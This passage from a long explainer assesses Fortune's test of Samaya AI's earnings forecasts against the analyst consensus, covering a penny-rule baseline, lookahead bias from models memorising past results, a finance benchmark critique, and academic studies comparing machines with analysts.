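By the same formula, testing more companies in the same fortnight wouldn't help much. With a correlation of 0.05, 200 companies in one season are equivalent to about 18 independent results, and adding more can't raise that above 20. Fifty companies in each of four seasons are equivalent to about 58, if the seasons are independent.

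### Adding a penny

Pure luck is therefore a poor explanation unless the results were quite strongly correlated. But 50% is also too low a baseline, because anyone who knows that most companies beat the consensus can do better without any research. They can use the penny rule, which adds one cent to the consensus for each company, or a similarly tiny amount, such as $1 million, when the forecast is for revenue.

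It works because a forecast win depends only on which forecast is closer. Let s be the earnings surprise and d the small amount added. The consensus misses by |s| and the new forecast misses by |s − d|. The new forecast wins when:

|s − d| < |s|

Squaring both sides gives s² − 2sd + d² < s², which simplifies to s > d/2. So adding a cent wins whenever the company beats the consensus by more than half a cent. If the consensus for Harrow Tools is $1.00, a forecast of $1.01 wins when Harrow reports $1.01, $1.05 or $3.00. It loses if Harrow reports $1.00 or less.

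When a company beats the consensus, the rule's forecast wins unless the beat is tiny. Tiny beats are possible because an average of several forecasts needn't be a whole number of cents (the consensus for Permian Resources was 62.5 cents). Adding a tenth of a cent instead of a cent would turn nearly all of them into wins. With a small enough d, the rule's win rate is practically the same as the share of companies that beat the consensus.

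### How many wins would the rule expect?

The answer depends on how the 50 forecasts were split between EPS and revenue, because companies beat EPS estimates more often than revenue estimates. Of the seven companies for which the metric is public, three had EPS forecasts and four had revenue forecasts, so an even split is a reasonable guess.

The table shows the expected number of wins under the penny rule for each mix, with the chance of 40 or more in brackets. The first row combines the 84% EPS beat rate MarketWatch reported in early November with the 66% revenue beat rate from EconoTimes in late October. The second row uses Prior's rates for the 454 companies that had reported by November 13, and the third uses five-year averages.

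| Beat rates (EPS, revenue) | All 50 on EPS | Half on each | All 50 on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early revenue figure (84%, 66%) | 42 wins (83%) | 37.5 wins (26%) | 33 wins (2%) |
| By November 13 (82.4%, 75.1%) | 41.2 wins (74%) | 39.4 wins (50%) | 37.6 wins (27%) |
| Five-year averages (78%, 70%) | 39 wins (44%) | 37 wins (21%) | 35 wins (8%) |

The second row is probably the best guide. The 66% figure covers only companies that reported by October 23, and *Fortune*'s test started on October 26, so it includes none of Samaya's 50 companies. It also looks low for a full season. Butters found that 76% of companies beat revenue estimates for the third quarter of 2025, based on a count made when nearly all of them had reported.

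If Prior's data firm counts beats the same way as FactSet, which supplied the 66%, then about 78% of the companies that reported after October 23 must have beaten revenue estimates. At that rate, the penny rule would win about 39 times even if all 50 forecasts had been for revenue.

Assuming an even split and the November rates, someone who added a penny to every consensus estimate would have had about a 50% chance of doing at least as well as Samaya. The 79% win rate expected from this rule is well within the confidence interval for Samaya's true win rate, 67% to 89%.

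The chances in the table also assume independent results. A correlation of 0.05 between results would spread the possible totals more widely, which matters most where 40 wins looked unlikely. The 2% in the top row would rise to roughly 15%.

The rule's chance of winning at least 40 of 50 EPS forecasts also depends on the earnings season. In the second quarter of 2026, 87% of companies beat EPS estimates, so the rule's expected score would have been 43.5 wins, with a 95% chance of reaching 40. In the last quarter of 2025, only 73% did, so its expected score would have been 36.5 wins, with a 17% chance of reaching 40.

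The 50 companies may also have differed from the S&P 500 as a whole. Beat rates vary a lot between industries, so the rule would have done better on a list with a larger share of health care companies than the index, and worse on one with a larger share of utilities.

### The number that the spreadsheet could settle

The number of companies among the 50 that beat the consensus is not public. If it were, this guesswork would be unnecessary, because the penny rule would have scored almost exactly that number.

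The number of companies that beat the consensus would also limit how many wins Samaya could have got from optimism alone. A forecast above the consensus wins only if actual earnings exceed the consensus by more than half the gap between the two. A larger gap makes this harder, so a forecaster who is always above the consensus can't win more often than one who is always above it by a tiny amount. If only 36 of the 50 companies beat the consensus, at least four of Samaya's 40 wins must have come from forecasts that were correctly *below* it. If 44 did, the penny rule would have won 44 times, four more than Samaya.

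The rule lost on at least three of the companies, because Verizon, Amazon and Google all reported less revenue than analysts expected. Samaya won on Verizon but lost on the other two. Both Samaya and the rule won on UPS, Palantir and Permian Resources. The rule won on Yum Brands, which beat the consensus by seven cents, but Samaya lost. So each won on four of the seven companies whose results are public in enough detail to check.

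The seven in that tie aren't a fair sample of the 50, since they include three of Samaya's ten losses. But the tie does show that Samaya and the penny rule can reach the same score in different ways. Samaya identified at least one company that was about to disappoint, which the penny rule can never do.

Samaya's forecasts below the consensus are therefore the most informative ones. Samaya was right about Verizon and wrong about Yum. If its forecasts for Amazon and Google were also below the consensus, as Roberts's wording suggests, it picked the correct side for three of the four. Only about a quarter of companies failed to beat the consensus on revenue that season, so a forecaster picking companies at random would rarely do this well. But Roberts chose which companies to write about, and Samaya could have made a dozen other forecasts below the consensus that were wrong. The full list of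 forecasts would show how many were below the consensus and how many of those companies fell short.

### Winning often and being accurate

The penny rule barely improves on the consensus, which is the best argument against it as an explanation. When Harrow reports $1.05, the rule's forecast of $1.01 is off by four cents and the consensus of $1.00 is off by five. The rule gains a cent whenever a company beats the consensus by at least that much and loses a cent whenever a company doesn't beat it. With an EPS beat rate of 84%, the average gain is about 0.84 − 0.16, or 0.68 cents per company. Adding a tenth of a cent instead of a whole cent would win just as often, but the average gain would be a tenth as large.

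Roberts writes that most of Samaya's 40 wins were by a considerable margin. If so, Samaya wasn't following anything like the penny rule. Its forecast for Palantir's revenue, for example, was $120 million above the consensus.

However, a large margin doesn't rule out a larger correction of the same simple kind. Imagine ten quarters in which the consensus for Harrow is always $1.00 and the surprises are −6, −2, 1, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11 cents. The consensus is wrong by an average of 5.6 cents. The penny rule wins eight of the ten quarters but cuts the average error only to 5.0 cents. Forecasting $1.05 every time is more accurate, with an average error of 3.8 cents, but it wins only seven quarters because it misses by four cents when the surprise is one cent.

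Five cents is the median of those ten surprises, and adding the median surprise always gives the lowest average absolute error that a fixed correction can achieve. Nobody knows the median of future surprises, but past surprises are public. A forecaster could win often, and by large margins, just by adding the amount by which companies usually beat the consensus.

### A fairer opponent

This suggests that the consensus plus the company's usual past surprise would be a better benchmark than either the consensus alone or the penny rule. For EPS, someone could add Harrow's median surprise over the last eight quarters to the current consensus. For revenue, it makes sense to use percentage surprises, because a growing company's surprises tend to grow with its sales. Each correction must use only results that were public before the forecast, to avoid lookahead bias.

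The median is safer than the mean because a single unusual quarter can distort the mean. Nike beat the consensus by 60 cents in the second quarter of 2026, mostly because of expected tariff refunds. In an average over eight quarters, this alone would add 7.5 cents to the correction for a company that analysts had expected to earn 12 cents, but it would barely change the median.

A cruder version gives every company the same correction. Before *Fortune*'s test began, the S&P 500's five-year average surprise was 7.5% for earnings and 1.8% for revenue, according to EconoTimes. The table compares the results of applying these corrections to the five companies with published forecasts with those of the penny rule. Errors are percentages of the reported figure, which for UPS is again the $1.69 that the company announced, not the $1.67 in *Fortune*'s article.

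| Company | Consensus | Penny rule | Consensus plus average surprise | Samaya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon (revenue) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| UPS (EPS) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Palantir (revenue) | 5.6% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Permian Resources (EPS) | 9.4% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Yum Brands (EPS) | 4.5% | 3.8% | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Average error | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Wins against the consensus | – | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

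All three alternatives win four of the five, but their average errors differ. The penny rule removes about a tenth of the consensus's error, and Samaya removes half. The crude correction, which uses two numbers from a news story and no knowledge of any company, achieves about three-quarters of Samaya's improvement. That share depends on the UPS result. With *Fortune*'s figure of $1.67, the crude correction would overshoot UPS by enough to lose there as well, leaving it with three wins and a little under 60% of Samaya's improvement.

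Samaya was still closer than the crude correction on every company except Yum, and much closer on Verizon, where raising the consensus made a bad estimate worse. That is what one would expect if Samaya's forecasts reflect information about individual companies. But these five companies aren't a random sample. Four of them beat the consensus, each by more than 3%, which favors any method that forecasts higher numbers. Two of the five are also wins that Roberts singled out as notable, which favors Samaya in particular.

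The crude correction might do much worse on the full list. S&P 500 companies' total earnings for the third quarter were only 2.7% above estimates, so adding 7.5% to the consensus would have overshot that total by 4.7%, a larger error than leaving the consensus alone. But adding 1.8% to revenue estimates would have halved the error for the companies that had reported by October 23, whose total revenue was 1.2% above estimates. These totals depend heavily on a few huge companies, and a correction based on each company's own record could do better or worse than either figure suggests.

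Comparing average errors across all 50 companies would show whether Samaya had learned more than how much companies usually beat the consensus by. If the consensus was off by an average of 5%, and both Samaya and the consensus plus each company's usual surprise were off by 3.5%, Samaya would be more accurate than Wall Street but no more accurate than that simple adjustment. If Samaya's average error was 2% instead, its forecasts would have to contain information that neither the consensus nor the companies' past surprises provide.

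Checking the difference company by company would also show whether one or two extreme results decide the average. A single season would still leave some doubt, because a benchmark based on past surprises tends to overshoot when surprises are unusually small, as they were that autumn. Samaya could then beat the benchmark just by raising the consensus less, but smaller increases would make it lose in a season of large surprises.

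## What is known about how Samaya makes its forecasts?

### The company and its technology

AI researchers from Google Brain, Meta's AI research lab, Amazon Web Services and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence founded Samaya in 2022, according to Kahn (2025), in *Samaya AI, startup building AI for financial services, raises $43.5 million*. The venture capital firm New Enterprise Associates led the $43.5 million round. Other backers included Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma. Morgan Stanley and several hedge funds were already using the software, and Samaya AI reports more than 10,000 seats at large banks.

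Samaya's backers are impressive for a young company, but they invested in research software more than a year before *Fortune*'s test, so their confidence is weak evidence about the earnings forecasts.

Raghu told Kahn that the founders expected specialized models to serve financial firms better than general-purpose ones. Samaya's first product splits each research task among many smaller language models, some of which check the others' output. Raghu said this greatly reduces the risk that the software invents facts.

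Along with the funding, Samaya announced a second system, Causal World Models, which builds a graph of causes and effects and uses it to answer a question. For a new tariff on steel, the graph might link the tariff to the price of steel, the price of steel to Harrow Tools' costs, and those costs to its profit. In a trial, Samaya used the system to model how the Trump administration's proposed tariffs would affect the whole US economy. NEA's *Samaya AI supercharging financial services* says the system makes quantitative predictions, so it seems closer to earnings forecasting than the research product does. It's unclear whether either system contributed to the forecasts for *Fortune*.

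### What the forecasts draw on

Raghu told Roberts that Samaya's public training material included filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Samaya will probably add analyst notes, although Raghu worries that they could bias the forecasts.

Public material can be enough to forecast some companies' earnings closely. An oil producer's revenue is roughly the amount it pumps multiplied by the oil price, and producers often publish guidance on how much they expect to pump. A careful reader could therefore get close to Permian Resources' EPS without unusual insight, though matching it to the cent also took some luck.

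A model's forecast can draw on both its training material and the newer documents it reads when making the forecast. Those documents could include analysts' estimates that were never in the training material.

The earnings research on Samaya AI's home page is a post called "What models remember about earnings", whose stated aim is to improve forecasts "through post-training". The system in *Fortune*'s test therefore probably had some training of this kind, although a general-purpose model with good instructions and a good search tool could also produce earnings forecasts.

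Several other details are unclear, including which language model Samaya started from, when that model's training data ends, and whether employees could change a forecast before sending it. It's also unclear whether each forecast came from a single run. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so averaging the results of, say, 20 runs can often give a more accurate number.

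### Does the system see the consensus?

The most important unknown is whether the system had the analysts' consensus when it made its forecasts. It could easily have had it, because Samaya used news reports, and news previews of earnings routinely quote the consensus. Samaya's commercial software also connects to FactSet and LSEG, which both sell consensus estimates, but the forecasting system may not use those connections.

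Seeing the consensus would make 40 wins much easier to achieve. Suppose first that the system never sees it, that its errors are unrelated to the analysts' errors, and that both sets of errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. The system's expected win rate is then:

(2/π) × arctan(typical consensus error ÷ typical AI error)

If the system's typical error is the same size as the consensus's, the ratio is 1 and the system wins 50% of the time. It wins about 70% of the time if its typical error is half as large, and 80% if it is about a third as large.

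In practice, the requirement is lower because the system and the analysts use the same guidance and make many of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the system would win 80% of the time with errors a little under half the size of the analysts', which would still be a big improvement on Wall Street. The penny rule shows that a system with access to the consensus can win just as often while being barely more accurate than the analysts.

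Some AI forecasters start from the consensus. Wall Street Arena is a public log of language models' earnings forecasts. Its *Forecast Audit Log* (2025) includes a forecast from Anthropic's Claude Opus that Apple would earn $2.68 a share, against a consensus of $2.65. The model's explanation attributes the gap mainly to the number of shares. It uses 14.92 billion shares and presumes that analysts use 15.0 to 15.1 billion. Multiplying each earnings-per-share estimate by its share count gives nearly the same profit, about $40.0 billion for the model and $39.8 to $40.0 billion for the analysts.

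If Samaya's system works this way, analysts' research is one of its inputs, so *Fortune*'s test compared analysts alone with analysts plus an AI. The forecasts would still be useful to an investor, who can also look up the consensus. But they wouldn't show that AI could replace the analysts, because the system might do much worse if analysts stopped publishing.

The published forecasts don't establish whether Samaya's system used the analysts' consensus. Among the five with full figures, Samaya's number ranged from 4.7% below the consensus for Yum Brands to 10.4% above it for Permian Resources. The system could have come that close by adjusting the consensus, or by using the same guidance as the analysts without having the consensus itself. Samaya could find out how much the consensus matters by forecasting the same companies twice, once with every mention of analysts' estimates removed from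 the documents.

### A benchmark for research, not forecasting

Samaya has published much more about how well its software answers research questions than about how it makes forecasts. On July 29, Samaya AI (2026) announced FrontierFinance, a benchmark for AI systems that do investment research. Finance experts wrote its 220 questions and 11,543 grading criteria. An easy question asks what EPS guidance Delta gave on its latest earnings call, while a hard one asks for a list of large biotech companies with late-stage trial results due in 2025, ranked by how much analysts disagree about what their shares are worth. Three language models judge whether an answer meets each criterion, and the majority decides.

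Samaya AI's launch post, *FrontierFinance*, gives the company's own system a score of 50.8%, meaning that its answers met about half of the rubrics on average. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came second with 49.2%, at roughly four times the cost. Two weeks later, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), who all work at Samaya, published a technical report, also titled *FrontierFinance*. It reports a higher score of 56.0% for Samaya's system but a smaller cost advantage, with Claude costing about 2.2 times as much. The higher score presumably came from a more expensive version of Samaya's system.

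These scores are weak evidence about earnings forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues excluded questions that ask for predictions. About three-quarters of the rubrics check facts that a system can look up. That skill matters for forecasting, since a system has to find Delta's guidance before it can use it. But Claude did nearly as well at launch, so the benchmark gives little reason to think Samaya's system is unusually good even at finding facts.

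Samaya also had an advantage as the benchmark's creator. Its experts wrote more than 4,500 questions, and it kept the roughly 4,300 unpublished ones for internal development and future releases. Samaya could therefore tune its system on thousands of questions by the same experts in the same style, while its competitors could not.

The Agentic Analyst, in *Finance AI benchmarks are misleading*, examined all 220 answer keys and found faults in 163. In 75 of those, the faults were serious enough to make a correct answer fail. For example, one question asks for the volume of beer Molson Coors sold, but 52 of the 53 essential data rubrics check its net sales instead.

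The newsletter's author is a former hedge fund analyst who admits to being a competitor of Samaya, so the audit included a blind check. Two AI models from rival companies reviewed 73 of the keys judged faulty, mixed with 20 that had seemed fine. Both models flagged problems in 67 of the 73, but in only five of the 20. They differed on how serious the problems were. One flagged 54 of the 73 as keys that would fail a correct answer, and the other flagged 29. So the faults are probably real, but it is uncertain how many are serious.

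The Agentic Analyst also points out that the launch ranking rests on a single run of each system, which makes a lead of 1.6 percentage points hard to distinguish from chance. The public version of the test also allows hindsight, because models can search the live web even for questions dated years earlier. One question from September 2024 is how markets would react to each possible outcome of that November's US election. A model answering it in 2026 can look up who won and what the markets did.

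### Why models' memories get in the way

Cutting off web access would not remove the hindsight, because a language model's training data may include coverage of the election or a company's earnings. This is the main obstacle to building an earnings forecaster. Decades of past quarters are available to learn from, but a modern model may already have been trained on the results of most of them.

A developer post-training a model on Harrow's third quarter of 2024 might give it only documents from before the report and ask for several forecasts. In one attempt, the model might work through Harrow's orders and costs and arrive at $0.94. In another, it might produce $0.91, the exact result, because its training data included a news story about the report. The developer's software would then adjust the model towards the closer forecast. Over thousands of quarters, this would teach the model to rely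 on its memory, which would improve its forecasts for old quarters but not for new ones.

The model's written reasoning may not show the problem. Both attempts might cover drill sales and steel prices, and the second might use assumptions that lead to $0.91.

It is legitimate for a model to use *earlier* results. An analyst who forecasts Harrow's third quarter knows what the company earned in the second, and a model should have that information too.

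In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested how much models remember about economic indicators, news headlines, stock returns and companies' conference calls. The models could recall exact values from before their knowledge cutoffs but not from later periods. This is good evidence that the accurate answers came from memory, because a model that was just good at estimating economic figures should have done about as well on both sides of the cutoff.

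Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that nobody can trust a model's forecasts for periods its training data covers. If a model gives $0.91 for a quarter in which Harrow earned $0.91, the figure may come from good reasoning or from memorized data, and the forecast looks the same either way. More test questions from the same period don't help, because each answer could also be memorized.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't remove that information from the model. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues tried this, the models' "forecasts" remained about as accurate as their recall. A model's knowledge of Harrow's results is spread across the same billions of numbers as its knowledge of accounting and English, so it has no simple way to calculate what it would have predicted without knowing those results.

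Another remedy is to hide names and dates to keep the model from recalling the company's results. This also failed, because the models could often identify a company from very few clues. For example, a document about an unnamed restaurant company that sells fried chicken, tacos and pizza in more than 100 countries is obviously about Yum Brands, and a mention of a pandemic or a new tariff narrows down the year. Removing every such clue would also remove most of what makes the document useful for forecasting.

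Developers can avoid the problem by using only quarters that companies reported after the model's cutoff, but there are few of them. A model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026 would have had only one full earnings season before *Fortune*'s test, or about 500 reports from the S&P 500. A model with a cutoff two years earlier would have had nine seasons and about 4,500 reports, but it would probably be less capable. The developer also has to set aside some of these reports for testing, since a model may also remember results it was trained on.

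### Measuring how much is memory

If developers can't prevent recall, they can try to detect it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, devised a statistical test with two steps. They first ask the model directly about an outcome, such as whether a share price rose, and tell it to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. The lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down":

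LAP = P(up) + P(down)

A LAP near 1 means the model answers as if the outcome were known, and one near 0 means it almost always answers "unknown". The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

In the second step, the model makes an ordinary forecast. For example, it reads a headline and judges whether the news is good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, which counts as +1, −1 or 0. In another version, it reads the transcript of an earnings call and judges whether the company will spend more or less on equipment and buildings over the next year. Gao, Jiang and Yan then check whether the forecasts are better when the LAP is higher, using an equation of this form:

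outcome = a + b × forecast + c × LAP + d × (forecast × LAP)

Here b measures how well the forecasts work when the model has no memory of the outcome, and d measures how much better they work when it does. Suppose b is 0.2 and d is 0.3, with outcomes in percentage points of share returns. Moving the forecast from neutral to good then goes with an extra return of 0.2 points when the LAP is 0 and 0.5 points when it is 1. Most of the apparent skill in the second case would come from memory. If d were zero, there would be no sign of lookahead bias.

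The average LAP drops sharply at the model's training cutoff, according to slides for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. This suggests that LAP measures memory, because a model that was merely overconfident would keep answering "up" or "down" after the cutoff.

A positive d could have another cause, though. A profit warning from a famous company gets heavy news coverage, so models are likely to remember it. It's also easy to tell from the headline alone that the shares will fall. If memorable events are generally easier to forecast, the forecasts will be better where the LAP is high, even if the model isn't using its memory.

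A developer could adapt the first step to earnings by asking a model whether Harrow beat the consensus in each past quarter, then removing quarters with a high LAP from the training data. This would remove the worst cases, but a quarter with a low LAP isn't necessarily safe. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that direct questions give only a lower bound on what a model has learned. It might not recall that Harrow beat the consensus in 2019, but still have learned from later articles that 2019 was a good year for toolmakers.

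It is harder to show how much these memories improve a forecast. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studied models that read central banks' communications to help estimate growth in GDP, an economy's total output. It compared modern models with ones that could not have seen the outcomes in training, and found that the modern models had memorized outcomes. However, the method for estimating GDP was no more accurate than the average of past growth, so there was little forecasting skill that memory could explain. Memory may matter more for earnings, because a single press release gives the exact answer.

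The same study used ChronoGPT, a small model whose developers control the dates of its training text. This is a cleaner solution, because a version trained only on text written through 2015 can't have memorized 2016 earnings. But each starting date needs its own version, and a small model is likely to interpret a company's filings less well than the best current models.

### Forecasting before the answer exists

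Forecasting in advance, as Samaya did for *Fortune*, avoids all of these difficulties. If Samaya's post-training had mostly taught its model to recall old results, the training would have been useless in October, when there was nothing to recall. But this protection depends on the forecasts having been made before the results were published.

Roberts could vouch for the timing because he had the spreadsheet. Wall Street Arena's method relies less on trusting one person. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from each forecast. Changing Apple's EPS from $2.68 to $2.78 would produce a completely different hash, and finding another forecast with the same hash is practically impossible. The log for December 28, 2025 lists 111 forecasts for 17 stocks, plus a hash for the day's list.

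Wall Street Arena stores the log in Git, a system for recording changes to files. This makes later tampering easier to notice, but Git's dates aren't proof on their own, because the owner of a project can rewrite its history. The evidence is much stronger if someone else saved a copy of the hashes before the companies reported. Hashing the whole list also makes it difficult to delete bad forecasts afterwards. Otherwise, with more than six forecasts per stock, someone could keep only the most accurate one.

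Samaya could use the same method without revealing its forecasts early. Before an earnings season, it could publish a single hash of its forecasts for every company in the S&P 500, then release the full list after the season for anyone to check. Only clients would have the forecasts while they were still valuable, and Samaya couldn't choose the companies or change the numbers afterwards.

Testing a model with advance forecasts is slow. A developer can run a backtest on ten years of earnings in an afternoon, but four earnings seasons of advance forecasts take a year, and by then the developer has probably replaced the model.

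## What do larger studies of AI against analysts show?

Backtests are much faster, and researchers have run them on thousands of past forecasts. In some studies the machines easily beat the analysts, while in others they did worse than a typical analyst. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the machine forecast, how far ahead, and whose forecasts it was compared with.

### From formulas to random forests

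From the late 1970s, economists tried to automate earnings forecasts with time-series models, which predict a company's earnings from its past earnings. A simple one might predict that Harrow Tools will earn what it earned in the same quarter last year, plus its recent growth. According to the literature review in *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), the main conclusion of almost two decades of this work was that analysts' forecasts were better. From 2000, researchers also tried formulas that use data from many companies to estimate how next year's earnings depend on this year's accounts. These didn't beat the analysts either, possibly because they often ignored the quarterly figures that analysts routinely use.

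*Using Machine Learning to Forecast Future Earnings* (2020) describes a program that forecast earnings more accurately than an older statistical method but less accurately than the analysts' consensus. The paper attributes the analysts' advantage to information they have that is hard to turn into numbers for a program.

In *Man versus Machine Learning*, van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) beat the analysts with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, then forecasts the average past result of each group. In the paper's example, the first question splits companies by their past earnings. A tree that stopped there would forecast EPS of $0.06 for the lower 57% of companies and $0.73 for the rest. Further questions, such as whether the share price is below some level, divide the groups again.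 The forest averages 2,000 trees, each built from a different random sample of the data, so that many of their mistakes cancel out.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues forecast earnings every month for periods from one quarter to two years ahead, using only information available at the time. The inputs included each company's past earnings and share price, 67 financial ratios, a few measures of the whole economy, and the analysts' own forecasts. The analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so the further ahead they looked.

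The analysts' forecasts were also among the random forest's most useful inputs, which means they contained information it could not get from the accounts and the economic data. Its accuracy therefore depended on the analysts' work, and it is best understood as a way of correcting their forecasts.

Companies were more likely to issue shares when analysts' forecasts were far above the machine's, sometimes up to two years before the earnings came out. Because managers know more about their companies than outsiders do, this is one sign that the correction captured a real bias in analysts' forecasts. The pattern differs from the walk-down, in which a company beats a low target and then sells shares, but both can happen because a forecast can start too high and end up too low.

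A later paper, *Expectations Matter*, evaluated many machine-learning forecasts that used different combinations of method, settings and data, and 80% of them failed to beat the analysts. A research team that tried dozens of combinations and published only the best result could easily mistake luck for skill. But the best choices stayed much the same over time, which luck wouldn't explain.

The most accurate version beat the analysts by correcting predictable errors in their forecasts. These errors were largely related to the analysts' previous forecast errors, the level of earnings they were forecasting and the company's share price. *Fortune*'s test lacked a simpler benchmark of this kind, which would add each company's usual earnings surprise to the consensus estimate. The machine's advantage has narrowed in recent years but remains substantial for small companies.

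*Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) questions whether a machine's forecast is a good standard for measuring analysts' bias. Random forests and similar methods rely on regularization, which helps keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. According to the paper, regularization can also make forecasts react too little or too much to news. If Harrow wins a contract worth ten cents a share and the machine adds only six, an analyst who correctly adds ten would look too optimistic by comparison. This problem doesn't affect a test like *Fortune*'s, which scores both sides against the reported earnings.

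### Language models that read filings

In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, companies' financial statements in a standard format with the names and dates removed. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, they found that the model was more accurate than analysts at predicting whether annual earnings would rise or fall. The result attracted interest because GPT-4 was a general-purpose model that nobody had trained for the task.

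Two later findings make the result less convincing. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that hiding names and dates doesn't reliably stop a model from recalling what happened, though a bare table of figures contains fewer clues than a page of text. Language models also did much worse when researchers asked them for an EPS figure rather than a direction.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) reported that test in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*. They used 13 open models, which anyone can download, and a collection of 45,964 quarterly filings from 2001 to 2024. Each model read the section of a filing in which managers discuss their results, typically about 6,500 words. It also received a summary of the analysts' forecasts and the company's rank on measures such as revenue growth and debt among companies that filed on the same day. It then forecast GAAP EPS for the next quarter.

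The strongest models had a smaller error than the median analyst in roughly 40% to 43% of cases and beat the best analyst in roughly 22% to 25%.

Losing to the median analyst is worse than losing to the consensus. Suppose five analysts forecast that Harrow will earn $0.98, $1.00, $1.01, $1.03 and $1.10, and it earns $1.05. Their errors are seven, five, four, two and five cents, so the median error is five cents. But the consensus, which is the average of their forecasts, is $1.024. It is off by only 2.6 cents because the one high forecast partly offsets the four low ones. A model that is off by four cents would beat the median analyst but lose to the consensus.

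The models also had information that could have helped them do better. They were given the consensus forecast, and repeating it would usually have matched or beaten the median analyst. They were also given a filing that came out after the analysts made their forecasts, although companies often announce the main figures before filing. Many of the results were probably in the models' training data too, which should have helped them if it had any effect.

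Wang and colleagues also tried a version they called anchoring, in which the model gave only an adjustment to the consensus. With a consensus of $1.00 for Harrow, for example, an answer of −0.02 would mean a forecast of $0.98. Anchoring raised the share of the model's forecasts that fell within the range of the analysts' forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error.

The reported increase of 10.8, apparently in dollars per share, is hard to believe. The instructions limited each adjustment to $3, so an anchored forecast should be within $3 of the consensus. For anchoring to add $10.80 to the average error, the consensus would have to be off by at least $7.80 more, on average, than the models' direct forecasts. Yet the direct forecasts lost to the median analyst more often than they won. A few extreme cases, or adjustments that exceeded the limit, could produce such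 a number.

With anchoring, the share of forecasts that beat the median analyst rose by only 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points, a much clearer difference. This makes sense because a forecast that stays near the average will rarely be the most accurate.

Wang's models had the consensus in both versions, and only the form of the answer changed, so the result is not evidence that Samaya should hide the consensus from its system.

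In *FinCall-Surprise*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models less information and a simpler question. They tested 26 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on 2,688 earnings calls from 2019 to 2021, in which executives present the quarter's results and take questions from analysts. Depending on the model, the input was a transcript, a transcript with three presentation slides, or an audio recording. Each model had to predict whether the company would beat or miss the consensus in its next report, about three months later. The test excluded surprises smaller than half the standard deviation of the analysts' forecasts.

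Fifteen of the 26 models were right more than 70% of the time, and the best was right 84%. But most of the models had learned little more than the penny rule. About 85% of the surprises in the data were beats, so a program that always answered "beat" would have been right more often than any of them.

GPT-5 was right only 62% of the time, partly because it predicted misses more often. Its published scores imply that it identified about 64% of the beats and 52% of the misses, whereas a coin toss would identify half of each. Shu and colleagues take this more balanced record as a sign of sounder financial reasoning, but the advantage over a coin toss was small.

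### Forecasts a year ahead

*The Prestakes of Stock Market Investing* (Bianchi, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study of the whole economy, found the largest advantage for a machine. It compared a machine-learning system's forecasts with those of investors, professional forecasters and analysts. The system was 63% more accurate than the median analyst at forecasting growth in corporate earnings, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026).

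The researchers trained the system on data from 1970 to 2005 and had it forecast each period up to 2023 with only the information available at the time. It used thousands of data series, including interest-rate surprises from the Federal Reserve and measures of sentiment from about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. Like the random forest, it worked by correcting people's forecasts, and it could depart from them only if similar departures had improved accuracy in a check on the period just before.

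The NBER summary doesn't define "more accurate". Studies like this often compare squared errors, which give large misses extra weight. If the 63% refers to the average squared error, the typical error (its square root) fell by about 39%, since √(1 − 0.63) is about 0.61.

However, the summary's chart shows only overall earnings growth, not the results of individual companies. The analysts expected growth of roughly 10% to 20% in most years, but earnings fell by about a third in the 2008 financial crisis. The machine also reacted late to some turning points, but it came much closer because it gave weight to signs of trouble in the credit markets. A forecaster could predict recessions very well and still be unable to estimate how many phones Verizon sold last quarter.

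The University of York's *AI outperforms humans in predicting company profits, study finds* (2026) describes a study that used accounting data from more than 21,000 US companies between 1967 and 2022 to predict whether each company's earnings would be higher or lower than the year before. The best method, a neural network, was right 70% of the time. Language models are also neural networks, but this one worked from figures rather than text.

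The university's announcement doesn't include analysts' results for the same companies, so the result doesn't fully support the headline. The announcement also omits the share of companies whose earnings rose. If 60% of them did, always predicting a rise would be right 60% of the time, and the network's 70% accuracy would be a modest gain.

In the study, the most useful information depended on the forecast horizon. The recent trend in quarterly earnings mattered most over one year, while the quality of the business, including how much profit it made on the money invested in it and how stable its finances were, mattered more over five years. A model that is good at one of these tasks may therefore be mediocre at the other, and neither is much like predicting earnings for a quarter that has already ended.

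### Why the results differ

The table compares these tests with *Fortune*'s.

| Test | What the machine forecast | How far ahead | Benchmark | Did the machine win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Binsbergen and colleagues | Each company's EPS | One quarter to two years | Analysts' forecasts | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Each company's GAAP EPS | About a quarter | Median individual analyst | No |
| Shu and colleagues | Beat or miss | About three months | Always predicting a beat | No |
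| Bianchi and colleagues | Overall earnings growth | About a year | Median analyst | Yes |
| University of York | Rise or fall in each company's annual earnings | One year | None reported | Unknown |
| *Fortune* | Each company's EPS or revenue | At least a day | Bloomberg consensus | Yes, for 40 of 50 companies |

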